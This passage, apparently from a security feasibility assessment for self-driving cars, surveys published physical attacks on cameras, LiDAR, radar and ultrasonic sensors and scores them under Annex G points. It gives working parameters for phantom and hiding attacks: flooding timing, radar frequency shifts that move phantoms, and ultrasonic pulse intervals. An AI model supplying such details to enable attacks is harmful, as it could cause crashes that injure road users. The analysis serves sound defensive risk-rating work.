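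Differences between models are just as hard to predict. Faster R-CNN was the easiest of the detectors to fool with Ma's false stop sign, which it detected in every frame. But the spinning display's full infrared circle on a real stop sign did not fool the same type of detector at any distance. A manufacturer cannot conclude from one attack that a network is robust or weak in general.

Results from a single scene can also mislead. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch succeeded on one recorded drive against all four networks tested, which plan a car's path directly from camera images. But over the whole benchmark, one of the four had a collision rate of at most 3.7 per cent.

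The usual distinction between cheap, unattended patches and light attacks that need an operator is less clear in these experiments. The table uses Annex G's points to rate how feasible the attacks are for someone repeating a published method. The levels are illustrative and assume that the pattern also works on the target car.

| Attack | Elapsed time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
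|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed picture that software reads as a sign | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High |
| Infrared lamp with printed film | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 12 | High |
| Spinning infrared display | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 | Medium |
| Flickering LED that tracks the car | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 27 | Very low |

The flickering LED scores 22 points more than the printed picture, and 9 of those points come from the window of opportunity. The LED's operator needs working equipment that follows each car, while the infrared lamp can be left behind a bush, just as a poster can be left on a wall.

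The lamp's high rating also holds only in dim light and for a camera without an infrared filter. The attack doesn't work on a camera with a filter, however little effort it takes. An analyst should record these conditions next to the rating, because the total of 12 points is the same for both cameras.

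## Experiments on LiDAR

For years, researchers tested LiDAR attacks almost only on one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. It fires its pulses in a fixed order, which makes phantom objects easier to create than on most later models. Tests since 2023 have covered newer sensors and moving cars. They support a lower feasibility rating for creating phantoms than the early results did, but a higher one for hiding real objects.

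### From ten false points to a whole car

A LiDAR registers any sufficiently strong pulse of the right wavelength as an echo if it arrives during the sensor's detection window. In 2015 researchers fooled a LiDAR by replaying its own pulses. In 2017 a second team predicted when a LiDAR would fire, which let them place false points closer to the sensor than their attack device was, but they could create only about ten points.

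Cao, Xiao and colleagues raised this to 60 points in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, within a strip 8 degrees wide. A real car just ahead covers about 15 degrees and returns some 2,000 points. None of the simple shapes they tried, such as a wall, made Baidu's Apollo software report an obstacle, so they searched for small patterns that its neural network would mistake for one. Ordinary optimisation succeeded in only 30 per cent of cases because it often got stuck on patterns that no small change could improve. Combining it with a broader search raised the success rate to about 75 per cent.

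Computed patterns succeeded against Apollo's perception software 75 per cent of the time. The attackers had full knowledge of the neural network and used a mathematical model instead of a real laser. The patterns also made Apollo brake hard or remain stopped at a traffic light, but only in simulation, not in a car on the road.

Better lenses and electronics soon made such patterns unnecessary on the VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, injected more than 6,000 points across over 80 degrees, enough to draw a complete car or person. Single points were off by about 10 centimetres (a timing error of 0.7 nanoseconds), and the whole shape jumped by about 35 centimetres (2.3 nanoseconds) between frames. Several software defences relied on attackers being unable to draw a complete object, so they no longer protect this sensor.

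### The same laser on newer sensors

Sato and colleagues also examined eight other LiDARs. The table gives results for the seven models on which they counted points. All seven were stationary and at most a few metres from the laser. The last column covers flooding, which overwrites true echoes with rapid pulses.

| LiDAR | Relevant feature | False points created | Real points removed (share within the affected angle) |
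|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 (2016) | None | 6,523 | 5,358 (78%) |
| Velodyne VLP-32c (2017) | Fires two pulses at once | 9,711 | 8,778 (72%) |
| Ouster OS1-32 (2019) | Random timing, unusual wavelength | 28 | 28 (44%) |
| Intel L515 (2019) | Random timing | 321 | 206,000 (91%) |
| Livox Horizon (2020) | Random timing | 19,182 | 19,200 (80%) |
| RoboSense Helios (2021) | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 (25%) |
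| Hesai XT32 (2020) | Pulse coding | 113 | 113 (2%) |

The team could choose the shape formed by the false points only on the VLP-16. On the VLP-32c, the attack beam hits the receivers for both pulses, so every false point appears twice at the same distance. Random timing scatters the points, and the standard deviation of the resulting distance error ranged from 1.5 metres on the Helios to 110 metres on the Leddar Pixell.

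The team could not find a laser diode for the Ouster's wavelength, and an attacker who finds one would probably do much better, so the sensor's low numbers should not lead to a low feasibility rating. The Helios's removal rate is also misleading because the sensor has an unusually tall field of view. In the central part, where cars and people appear, the rate was similar to that of the other sensors.

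Some detectors can still mistake scattered points for a car. In simulations based on the measured errors, a phantom car fooled five detectors in 80 to 100 per cent of cases when the firing was predictable. Random timing reduced the attack's average success rate against each detector to between 16 and 34 per cent. All five were trained on KITTI, a public driving dataset. The team then tested one type of detector, PointPillars, with different training data. Under random timing, the average success rate was 10 per cent against the version in Apollo, 16 per cent after training on Waymo's data, 90 per cent on Lyft's and 100 per cent on nuScenes, another public dataset.

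The detector versions trained on Lyft's data and nuScenes detect a car from as few as ten points, so it is easy to make them detect a phantom car but hard to hide a real one from them. To rate phantom attacks, a manufacturer therefore has to test its own detector with scattered points as well as check the LiDAR's data sheet.

Attackers can also use phantoms to confuse a vehicle about its own position. *SLAMSpoof* demonstrated this on a moving robot, and *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) extends the attack to more kinds of surroundings. The attacker still needs to know the LiDAR's scan pattern, and the researchers expect random timing or pulse coding to limit the attack.

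### Removing real points

The first removal attack, from 2017, blinded the sensor with a strong continuous beam and hid a metal plate about 40 centimetres across for less than four seconds. A later method shifts an object's points so close to the LiDAR that the sensor discards them as unreliable. This method works very well on the VLP-16 but requires the sensor to fire its laser pulses at predictable times.

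Flooding does not. The attacker fires pulses more often than the LiDAR does, so one always arrives soon after each genuine pulse leaves. If the attack pulses are a time *T* apart and *c* is the speed of light, the false distance *d* is random, anywhere in the range

0 ≤ *d* ≤ *cT* / 2

One attack pulse per microsecond scatters a pedestrian's LiDAR points across 150 metres. In an outdoor test by Sato and colleagues, Apollo stopped detecting five real cars for over ten seconds.

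The attack does not have to last that long. The team simulated Apollo approaching a stationary car at 40 km/h, ten times for each setting. With the VLP-16, the VLP-32c or the Helios, Apollo crashed every time if the attack began at least 18 metres before the obstacle, a distance it covers in 1.6 seconds at that speed. If the attack began at 10 metres, Apollo crashed in at most one run out of ten. Random timing on the Helios gave no useful protection in these simulations, although it had reduced the success rate against single frames. With the XT32, Apollo never crashed.

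Flooding leaves a conspicuous cloud of random points, which software could use to detect the attack. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) extended the team's later driving tests to cover such detection. Detecting the attack doesn't recover the lost object, but the car could slow down in response.

Recovering the object is difficult because the points from a jammed sensor contain almost no information about the scene. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) therefore proposes reconstructing the scene from the whole received signal, before the sensor reduces it to points.

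### Pulse coding and faster pulses

The XT32 sends its pulses in pairs and varies the gap between them. It accepts an echo only if the gap matches, within some tolerance *T*ₐ. The original purpose was to keep neighbouring LiDARs from disturbing each other, but the check also rejects most attack pulses. If these are a time *T* apart, the chance that two of them match the gap is roughly

*P* = min(1, *T*ₐ / *T*)

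An attacker who fires fast enough will therefore always pass the check. But firing faster overheats the laser, and its pulses become too weak to override the true echo. Ordinary flooding never removed more than about 20 per cent of the points from the XT32 or from Hesai's AT128, a newer model with pulse coding.

Sato and colleagues avoided the overheating by firing only while the LiDAR was sweeping across the object they wanted to hide, which leaves the laser off for about 97 per cent of the time. In a stationary test, this removed all the points on the AT128 and 96 per cent on the XT32 within an area 20 degrees wide. Widening the area to 60 degrees cut the XT32's figure to 38 per cent. Outdoors, the attack hid a car 12 metres from an XT32 with 98 per cent success over 15 seconds. A third sensor with pulse coding, the Livox Mid-360, accepted false pulses so readily that ordinary flooding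 was enough.

Longer codes would be harder to match, but eye-safety rules limit the laser's power. If a sensor uses *N* pulses for each measurement, each pulse can have only 1/*N* of the power, and the range falls to about 1/√*N* of its original value, so four pulses would halve it. Sato and colleagues recommend random timing for all future LiDARs because it does not reduce the range.

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, published in October 2026, notes that adapted attacks still work against timing-based codes. It presents a LiDAR chip whose defence should hold even if the attacker knows the design, because the sensor picks new random values for every shot. This is a better basis for a feasibility rating than a secret code, which a later attacker could learn from a spare unit.

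### A target at 60 km/h

In earlier laser tests, the target moved at no more than 5 km/h relative to the attacker, and the range was at most 15 metres. The main obstacle was finding the LiDAR. A camera with image recognition located it in every test at 5 metres and in none at 10. Sato and colleagues instead used an infrared camera, which picks up the LiDAR's own pulses. This works at night and for any LiDAR model that uses the same wavelength. A LiDAR has to emit light to measure anything, so it cannot avoid being detectable this way.

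The team put the device beside a straight, flat private road, with a pedestrian 10 metres from it. A driver approached four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian, given as a range across the six speeds. It also shows the share missed without an attack.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon, flooding | Horizon, no attack | AT128, timed flooding | AT128, no attack |
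|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 81–100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 73–87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96–100% | 0% | 40–50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 76–97% | 0% | 61–72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 59–93% | 50% | 27–44% | 68% |

Speed made little difference to either attack, so the tracking worked. On the Horizon, the attack worked down to the braking distance of 20 metres, which excludes reaction time.

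The result for the AT128 is much weaker. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without an attack as with one. The researchers say this is because their light sensor often failed to catch the LiDAR's sweep. A car that first detects a pedestrian at 35 metres can still stop from 60 km/h if it reacts quickly. For a fast car whose LiDAR uses pulse coding, the experiment therefore shows that the equipment can reach the target, but not that a collision would follow.

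The attack's success depended heavily on equipment quality. At 60 km/h and 20 to 30 metres, a single beam through a one-inch lens removed 61 per cent of the pedestrian's points from the Horizon's data, while two beams through two-inch lenses removed 97 per cent. The detector seemed to miss the pedestrian completely only when at least 95 per cent of the points were removed, so a cheaper copy of the rig might fail.

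The team also projected a phantom wall in front of a car carrying a VLP-32c at 60 km/h. The wall averaged 1,016 points at 20 to 30 metres but only 248 at 50 to 60 metres. A vehicle travelling at 15 km/h under Autoware, an open-source driving system, stopped for a similar wall. Random timing prevents this attack, even with the better tracking.

The rig is also limited to turning sideways and has to stand at the height of the LiDAR, so a hill or a bumpy road would spoil its aim.

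### Radio interference with the electronics

Wires and circuit tracks inside a LiDAR act as small antennas. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this to attack five commercial sensors with radio waves instead of light. Interference with the receiving circuit shifted measured distances by up to 10 centimetres. A stronger effect made points disappear, and a carefully shaped signal created more than 16,000 false points on a VLP-16.

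Their other attack targets the sensor's self-checks. A LiDAR monitors its temperature, supply voltage and motor, partly because a laser that stops turning could injure somebody's eyes. Interfering with these monitors makes a working sensor register a fault. It may then discard its data or shut down until somebody restarts it by hand. The attack shut down a VLP-16 and a newer RoboSense sensor. Random timing and pulse coding should not help against this attack, because it doesn't imitate an echo.

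The attacker needs a signal generator, an amplifier and an antenna, all of which are commercially available. Finding a frequency that works takes a wide search, but the attacker can do this at home on a LiDAR of the same model and use cheaper equipment afterwards. The attacker does not need to know anything about the perception software. Jin and colleagues hid an object from 5 metres away without aiming precisely, a far shorter range than the laser's 110 metres. A car travelling at 60 km/h is within 5 metres of a roadside antenna for at most 0.6 seconds, but the attacker could instead follow it in a vehicle carrying the equipment.

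### Mirrors, cloth and shaped objects

Attacks that modify the environment don't require this timing or aiming. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) laid a flat mirror sheet on the road, which deflects the LiDAR's pulses away from the sensor and leaves a hole in the point cloud. Real cars also leave holes because they block the view of the road behind them, and some detectors have learned to associate these holes with cars.

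The cause lies in the training data, because the people who labelled the KITTI collection also marked cars that the LiDAR barely registered. Of 28,242 marked cars, 332 have no points and 2,820 have ten or fewer. In physical tests, a PointPillars detector trained on KITTI reported a car at the sheet's position in every frame at 10 metres and in 98 per cent of frames at 15 metres. A second detector, SECOND-IoU, did so in 98 per cent of frames at 10 metres. In simulation, the attack worked on several detectors at distances between 11 and 21 metres.

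Random timing and pulse coding cannot stop this attack, because the sensor measures correctly and receives no echo. The defence has to be in the software. Kobayashi and colleagues propose a check on detected objects that rejected all the phantoms in their tests. KITTI's strict labelling rules require a label even for a car without any LiDAR points, so retraining on data with less strict rules might also help. A detector that never learned from labels like KITTI's may be less susceptible.

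An absorbing material also removes points. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) used black cloth that absorbs more than 95 per cent of the infrared light, and almost no points remained where it covered an object. The researchers wanted to confuse the vehicle's estimate of its own position, so they did not test whether a car would hit an object under the cloth. It might not, because Kobayashi and colleagues list absorbing materials among those that can create a false car.

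Shaped objects take more work because attackers must compute a form whose echoes mislead the detector, then print or build it. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) cites an object on a car's roof that hid the whole car with 80 per cent success. *OBJVanish* (2025) finds that older methods that move individual points by computation rarely make an object vanish completely and are hard to carry out physically. It instead alters models of pedestrians and tests them in simulated scenes.

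*Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) points out that the usual limits on an adversarial object's size and smoothness do not guarantee that it can be built. Researchers have also largely neglected how strongly the object's surface reflects laser light. Analysts should therefore not use a success rate from simulation unless someone has built the object and scanned it with LiDAR.

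### Ratings for parked, slow and fast cars

The following totals use Annex G's points for an attacker who repeats a published method. The levels are illustrative. Every signal attack starts with 10 points: 4 for up to a month of work and 6 for expert skill. The window of opportunity adds 1 point for a parked car, 4 for a slow one and 10 for a fast one. Equipment adds 4 points if it is specialised and 7 if the attacker must build a tracking rig or time the flooding to the sensor's sweep.

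| Attack | Parked or waiting | Up to about 5 km/h | 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding without pulse coding, or a phantom on a LiDAR with predictable firing | 15, medium | 18, medium | 27, very low |
| Timed flooding against pulse coding | 18, medium | 21, low | 27, very low |
| Radio interference | 15, medium | 18, medium | 24, low |
| Mirror sheet in the lane | 5, high | 5, high | 5, high |

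The car's speed relative to the attacker matters more than its speed on the road. Sato and colleagues list an earlier experiment in which the operator aimed by hand at a LiDAR moving in parallel, up to 15 metres away. An attacker who could do this from the next lane of a motorway would need no tracking rig, and the total for flooding would return to 18. But they would have to keep pace with the victim and may end up in the crash.

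A parked car is the easiest target but usually the least useful to an attacker, because hiding an object from it does no harm until it pulls away. However, a phantom object in front of a car waiting at a traffic light can block a junction for as long as the attacker keeps it there, so analysts should rate waiting cars separately for that kind of damage.

The mirror sheet scores only 1 point for preparation. It scores 4 for a moderate window, because somebody has to lay it in the lane during a quiet period. Kobayashi and colleagues note that an attacker can reuse their published dimensions without repeating the calculations, so the sheet takes no expertise. Traffic and dirt would probably spoil it soon.

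Speed affects how well the attack works, though it does not change the sheet's points. At 60 km/h, a car covers the range from 21 to 11 metres in 0.6 seconds, and a LiDAR that scans ten times a second records about six frames in that time. At 20 km/h it records about 18, which gives the software three times as many chances to report the false car before the real one drives over it.

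## Experiments on radar

A false LiDAR echo only has to arrive at the right moment, but a false radar echo must also match the radar's chirp and indicate a believable speed, because radar measures speed directly. Early attackers avoided part of the problem by connecting their device to the radar with a cable. Since 2020, several teams have attacked radars over the air, but none of the four main experiments combines the commonly used 77 GHz band, a radar with unknown settings and a moving vehicle.

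### Distance and speed from a chirp

Radar calculates distance from the beat frequency *f*, the frequency of the tone that results from mixing a chirp with its echo. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, describe how software picks out this tone with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. If a chirp climbs through a frequency range *B* in a time *T* and *c* is the speed of light, the distance is

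*R* = *cfT* / 2*B*

Suppose a radar chirp rises by 1 GHz in 20 microseconds, or 50 MHz per microsecond. An attacker who delays an echo by 200 nanoseconds raises the beat frequency by 10 MHz, which corresponds to 30 metres of extra distance.

A single chirp is too short to measure speed, so the radar sends a series, often 256, and compares the phase of the tone (its position within the wave cycle) from one chirp to the next. This is how it measures the Doppler shift. If the phase changes by Δ*φ* between chirps and *λ* is the wavelength, the speed is

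*v* = *λ*Δ*φ* / 4π*T*

At 77 GHz the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres. A car approaching at 10 metres per second moves only 0.2 millimetres in 20 microseconds, but this changes the phase by about 37 degrees. The radar also uses phase to find an object's direction, by comparing the signals received at antennas mounted side by side.

### Timing, strength and direction

A filter in the radar removes beat frequencies above about 10 to 20 MHz, as Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) explain in *MadRadar*. With the chirp above and a limit of 15 MHz, a false chirp has to start within 300 nanoseconds of the real one to register. Placing a phantom takes more precision, since an error of 20 nanoseconds moves it by 3 metres. *RadarCom* (2026), a method that lets car radars exchange data, needs them to align only to within microseconds, but an error of one microsecond would misplace a phantom by 150 metres.

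The radar also spends little of its time receiving. Ordean and Garcia (2022), in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, give the example of a radar that is active for only 2.56 milliseconds of a 200-millisecond cycle.

An attacker needs little power to spoof a radar because the attacker's signal travels only one way and weakens with the square of distance, whereas a real echo travels out and back and weakens with the fourth power. The attacker has to adjust the power as the phantom object moves, or the false echo will look too strong for its distance.

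Direction is a bigger constraint for a roadside attacker. *Who is in Control?* (Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) reports reliably reaching a radar from up to 26 metres away, but only within about 10 degrees of straight ahead. If the device stood 3 metres to the side of the car's path, it could reach the radar only while the car was about 26 to 17 metres away, a stretch the car covers in half a second at 60 km/h. A stronger antenna would lengthen that stretch, and an attacker driving ahead in the same lane would avoid the problem.

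### Jamming and transmitted phantoms

Jamming takes the least knowledge, because the attacker only has to fill the radar's band with strong noise. *mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain and colleagues, 2023) points out that jamming is also easy to detect, since the radar plainly stops working.

To create a phantom object, an attacker has to transmit a copy of the radar's chirp. In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov and Wool (2021) used a single rogue radar to fake distance and speed together, in a way consistent with how vehicles move. According to Vennam and colleagues, 15-metre cables connected the rogue radar to the victim radar.

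Sun and colleagues tested their attack over the air on a commercial 60 GHz radar mounted on a Lincoln test car. They drove the car through a parking lot at about 16 km/h, past attacking devices at the roadside. The attackers knew the chirp from the radar's data sheet. Their equipment needed 1 to 3 microseconds to recognise it, but an echo from 50 metres returns in a third of a microsecond, so they sent the false echo in a later cycle. A separate radar tracked the car so that they could keep the false object in a plausible place.

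The team passed the radar's output to Baidu's Apollo software, which made some hazardous driving decisions. This is stronger evidence than a false radar point alone, but weaker than a crash test would provide.

An attacker could also fake a phantom's direction, but needed two devices to do it. With one device 10 degrees to the left of the radar's axis and the other 10 degrees to the right, the radar placed a phantom at 3 degrees. When one device transmitted more strongly, the phantom moved to 7 degrees. The two signals did not need to be synchronised.

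Ordean and Garcia extended the attack to 77 GHz, attacking with a second radar of the same model as the victim. Both radars were stationary, 4 metres apart. The researchers knew the chirp settings but did not synchronise the radars. The attacking radar sent chirps at slightly shorter intervals than the victim, so some arrived while the victim was receiving. The delay between the two radars' chirps kept changing, which made the phantom appear to move.

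### Hiding an object in clutter

Most radar software reports an object only if its echo stands out from the surrounding signal. A common method averages the signal strength at neighbouring distances and speeds and sets the detection threshold above that average. An attacker can hide a real object by adding clutter around it, which raises the threshold above the strength of the object's echo.

Hunt and colleagues hide an object by placing a false echo on top of the real one and altering the false echo's slope very slightly, which smears it over an extra 1 to 3 metres. To make an object appear somewhere else, they hide the real one and add a phantom at the new position.

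In a simulation of this attack from 75 metres away, the radar's chance of detecting an object fell steeply beyond about 25 metres, where the attacker's signal became as strong as the real echo. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, so if the object reappeared at 25 metres, the car would have 0.3 seconds to react.

An attack's effect depends partly on the radar's detection method. Some radars rank the neighbouring values and set the detection threshold using the value at a fixed position in the ranking, instead of the average, so a few strong values affect the threshold less. When Ordean and Garcia raised the noise around real objects, the averaging method lost all of them, but the ranking method still detected a metal corner reflector, which returns an unusually strong echo. Hunt and colleagues expect their attack to work against ranking too, but have not demonstrated it.

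### Learning an unknown chirp

The attacker in Hunt and colleagues' study does not know the victim radar's chirp settings at the start. The attacker's device records the radar's transmissions, plots frequency against time and fits a line to each chirp to find its slope and starting time. It averages these over many chirps and predicts when the next series will begin. Six series are enough, and they take 0.18 seconds at the simulated rate of 33 series per second. A car at 60 km/h travels 3 metres in that time.

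In simulations of 77 GHz radars, over 90 per cent of the attack frames succeeded, and nine in ten of the successful phantoms were within about 1.3 metres of the intended distance. The physical prototype was much less precise because its radio hardware could not reach the automotive band. It operated at 1.5 GHz against a victim radar the team had built from the same hardware, and nine in ten phantoms were within 9.7 metres of the intended distance.

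Even so, with the attacker and the victim 15 metres apart, a car driving away at 9 metres per second vanished from the radar data as soon as the attack began. In another test, the attacker drove ahead of the victim with the device in the boot. The victim's radar lost the attacker's car and detected a phantom coming towards it, while the real car was pulling away. The team processed the victim's data afterwards, so the tests did not show how driving software would react.

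When the victim radar randomly varied its starting times by up to about 3 microseconds, the attacker could no longer predict them well enough to place a phantom accurately. But the attacker's device detected the variation and instead spread clutter over about 1,000 metres, which still hid the target. LiDAR flooding overcomes random timing in much the same way.

### Returning the radar's own signal

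Vennam and colleagues use a device that doesn't need to time its transmissions. It receives the radar's signal, shifts the frequency, amplifies the signal and sends it back. Because the radar calculates distance from a frequency difference, the shift makes the device appear nearer or farther away. Delaying the signal could only make the device appear farther away.

The shift also changes the measured speed, but a noticeable change in speed takes a much smaller shift than a noticeable change in distance. In one example, the chirp rises by 1.95 MHz per microsecond and repeats every 250 microseconds, or 4,000 times a second. A shift of 4 kHz, or any multiple of it, changes the measured distance but not the measured speed, because the phase completes whole cycles between chirps. Each 4 kHz step moves the phantom by about 30 centimetres. The attacker can therefore use a shift of 392 kHz to move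 the phantom by 30 metres and add 320 Hz to change its speed by 2 metres per second.

The team tested the device outdoors against a commercial 24 GHz radar at distances of 30 to 100 metres. In one test the radar was on a moving car and the device stood on a tripod. The median error was 1.8 per cent for distance and 2.7 per cent for speed. The team reports these as "success rates" of 98.2 and 97.3 per cent, but they measure how accurately the device placed the phantom, not how many attempts worked, so they are not comparable with the success rates of camera attacks.

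A device that reflects the radar's signal preserves any changes the radar makes to its chirps, which weakens several defences. Sun and colleagues propose that a radar vary its signal at random and reject echoes that do not match, but the device's echo will usually match. The same applies to the random frequency hopping that *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (2026) examines as a remedy for accidental interference. Changing the slope with every chirp would work better, because the attacker could no longer calculate the right shift, but it would make the radar's processing considerably more complex.

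The device cannot change its apparent direction. An attacker in the lane ahead doesn't need to, because a phantom straight ahead is most likely to cause braking. A car with both 24 and 77 GHz radars could identify the phantom because only one of them would detect it. A high-resolution radar might also identify the phantom by its lack of a vehicle's outline.

### Passive materials

Some attacks on radar modify the environment and need no transmitter. MetaWave uses tags made of metamaterials, whose fine structure changes how they reflect radio waves. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) reports that across 20 environments these tags manipulated the radar's measurements of distance with 97 per cent accuracy, direction with 96 per cent and speed with 91 per cent. The tags can make false objects appear to the radar or hide real obstacles from it.

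A tag is cheap and works unattended, but the attacker has to design it for a particular scene and know enough about the radar's settings. Hunt and colleagues add that the attacker cannot move the phantom once the tag is in place. The high accuracy therefore supports a high applicability rating only for places and radars like those tested. A poster that software classifies as a stop sign depends much less on its location.

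Other researchers have pursued the idea. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) cites TileMask, a 2023 passive attack on radar object detection, and a countermeasure called mmGuard.

### Radar's reputation as the harder target

Ordean and Garcia attribute the slow progress of radar attacks to the high frequencies, specialised hardware, fast clocks and built-in protection against noise. These are real obstacles, but the small number of studies makes radar look safer than the physics alone would justify. Hunt and colleagues noted in 2023 that security researchers had only recently turned to car radars, after many studies of cameras and LiDAR. The main experiments leave different gaps:

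| Experiment | Victim radar | Chirp settings known in advance | Distance from attacker | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 60 GHz, commercial | Yes | Up to 26 m | Car at about 16 km/h |
| Ordean and Garcia | 77 GHz, commercial | Yes | 4 m | None |
| Hunt and colleagues | 1.5 GHz, built by the team | No | 15 m in the stationary tests | Also tested between two moving cars |
| Vennam and colleagues | 24 GHz, commercial | No | 30 to 100 m | Also tested with the radar on a moving car |

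The last two experiments largely remove the white-box assumption, at least for the chirp. Hunt and colleagues' attacker still has to know the victim's position and speed and, to hide an object, that object's position and speed too. A camera or another radar could supply this information.

However, learning the chirp takes few points off an attack's feasibility score. Ordean and Garcia found the settings in user manuals and promotional material, and noticed that different radars often share them. Under Annex G, knowing the settings scores 0 points if they are public, or 3 if only a carmaker and its suppliers have them. An analyst who gave the early attacks 11 points because researchers called them white-box would have underrated their feasibility.

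Learning the chirp can make the attack harder because it requires better equipment. Car radars in the 77 GHz band can sweep through up to 4 GHz, and Hunt and colleagues estimate that the parts to convert signals to and from this band would cost tens of thousands of dollars, not including an expensive board to record them. Vennam and colleagues suggest scanning the band in pieces, which needs less bandwidth but more time. An attacker who can look up the chirp settings may be able to use a second car radar instead, as Ordean and Garcia did.

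The following ratings are illustrative. The first four rows assume that the attacker repeats a published method.

| Attack | Elapsed time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second radar aimed at a waiting car | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Passive tag designed for one radar and place | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 18 | Medium |
| Reflecting device on a car ahead | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 21 | Low |
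| Reflecting device at the roadside, victim at 60 km/h | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 27 | Very low |
| First 77 GHz device that learns the chirp, on a car ahead | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 34 | Very low |

The first total is the same as for flooding a LiDAR without pulse coding on a waiting car, and the fourth is the same as for that attack on a car at 60 km/h. Radar is clearly harder to attack than a camera, which a printed picture can fool, but these experiments do not show that it is much harder to attack than LiDAR. The very low rating in the last row depends mostly on development time. As with the laser rig, a published design would cut the next attacker's total to 21, which would raise the rating to low.

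## Experiments on ultrasonic sensors and microphones

Ultrasonic sensors on vehicles time the echoes of their own pulses, mainly for parking, while exterior microphones only receive sound, mainly to detect sirens. Researchers have attacked ultrasonic sensors on real cars since 2016. Microphones get less attention. *Survey of navigational perception sensors' security in autonomous vehicles* (Solanki, Al Amiri and colleagues, 2025) lists LiDAR, cameras, radar, GPS and ultrasonic sensors as possible targets, but not microphones.

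### Jamming a car that parks itself

Parking sensors work at 40 to 50 kHz. *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Xu and Liu, 2016) describes a typical cycle. The sensor transmits for about 0.3 milliseconds, and its membrane keeps vibrating for another 0.7 milliseconds, so the sensor cannot detect anything closer than about 17 centimetres. It then treats the first strong enough echo as coming from the nearest obstacle and ignores later ones.

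The team aimed a continuous ultrasonic tone at eight models of stand-alone sensor. Some sensors compare the incoming sound with a fixed threshold, so they registered the tone as an immediate echo and reported an obstacle within 10 centimetres. Others raise their threshold in noisy surroundings, so the true echo fell below it and they reported no obstacle. An attacker can find out which kind a car has by testing a spare sensor.

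Like the second kind, cars from Audi, Volkswagen, Ford and Tesla stopped detecting the obstacle in front of them and gave no warning. The attack worked on a Tesla Model S from 10 metres away. The Tesla hit the obstacle both when parking itself and when moving under its Summon function with the driver outside. Curran and colleagues complain that studies of sensor attacks rarely show what the vehicle then does, but this test did.

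To cause collisions, the jammer had to be much closer to the car, within 1 metre, or within 20 centimetres when a hobby circuit board powered it. An attacker could get it that close by hiding it on the obstacle. But parking sensors have a range of about 2 metres, so a car coming from farther away might detect the obstacle before the jamming takes effect. The test does not show whether the car would drive on once jammed.

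The equipment for the ultrasonic tests cost no more than $40, according to Futurism's *Tesla Hacked*. In the same article, Wenyuan Xu, who led the research, says that only highly motivated attackers with budgets could launch such attacks. That seems to understate how feasible the ultrasonic attacks are, and probably reflects the team's radar tests, which required professional laboratory instruments.

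### Phantom obstacles and the pulse schedule

Unlike jamming, creating a phantom obstacle requires timing. Sound takes 11.7 milliseconds to travel 2 metres and back, and a false echo has to arrive within that period. This window is long compared with the nanoseconds required for LiDAR and radar. However, a car may send only one pulse every 100 milliseconds, so a single false pulse sent at random has less than a 12 per cent chance of arriving while the sensor is waiting for an echo.

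Yan and colleagues therefore sent a pulse every few milliseconds. The parking display showed obstacles that did not exist, or distances that kept changing. The slides for their talk, by Liu, Yan and Xu, show that the displayed distance changed on an Audi as well as on the Tesla. Futurism reported that an imaginary obstacle also stopped the Tesla from parking, but the team's paper describes only false readings.

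A steadier phantom requires knowledge of the sensor's schedule. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing and Enhancing the Security of Ultrasonic Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles*, produced steady false readings in a laboratory this way. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *SoundFence*, explain why it can be surprisingly easy. Some sensors wait for a fixed time *T*₁ after each echo before they send the next pulse. Once a false echo has got through, it determines when the next pulse leaves. To place a phantom at a distance *d*, the attacker repeats the false pulse at intervals of

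*T* = *T*₁ + 2*d* / *v*

where *v* is the speed of sound. If *T*₁ is 100 milliseconds, an interval of 105.8 milliseconds puts the phantom at 1 metre. The attacker does not need to know when the sensor fires or how far away it is, and can simply keep trying until one pulse lands. With a 10 per cent chance per attempt, 22 attempts succeed at least once in 90 per cent of cases.

The car's movement causes only a small error at parking speed. If the car moves a distance *m* towards the attacker between two pulses, the sound has less far to travel and the reading is too short by *m*/2. The error is 7 centimetres at 5 km/h and about 74 centimetres at 50 km/h. Lou and colleagues walked with a hobby sensor and an attacking device fixed to a suitcase instead of testing a car. The sensor registered most of the false distances despite the shaking.

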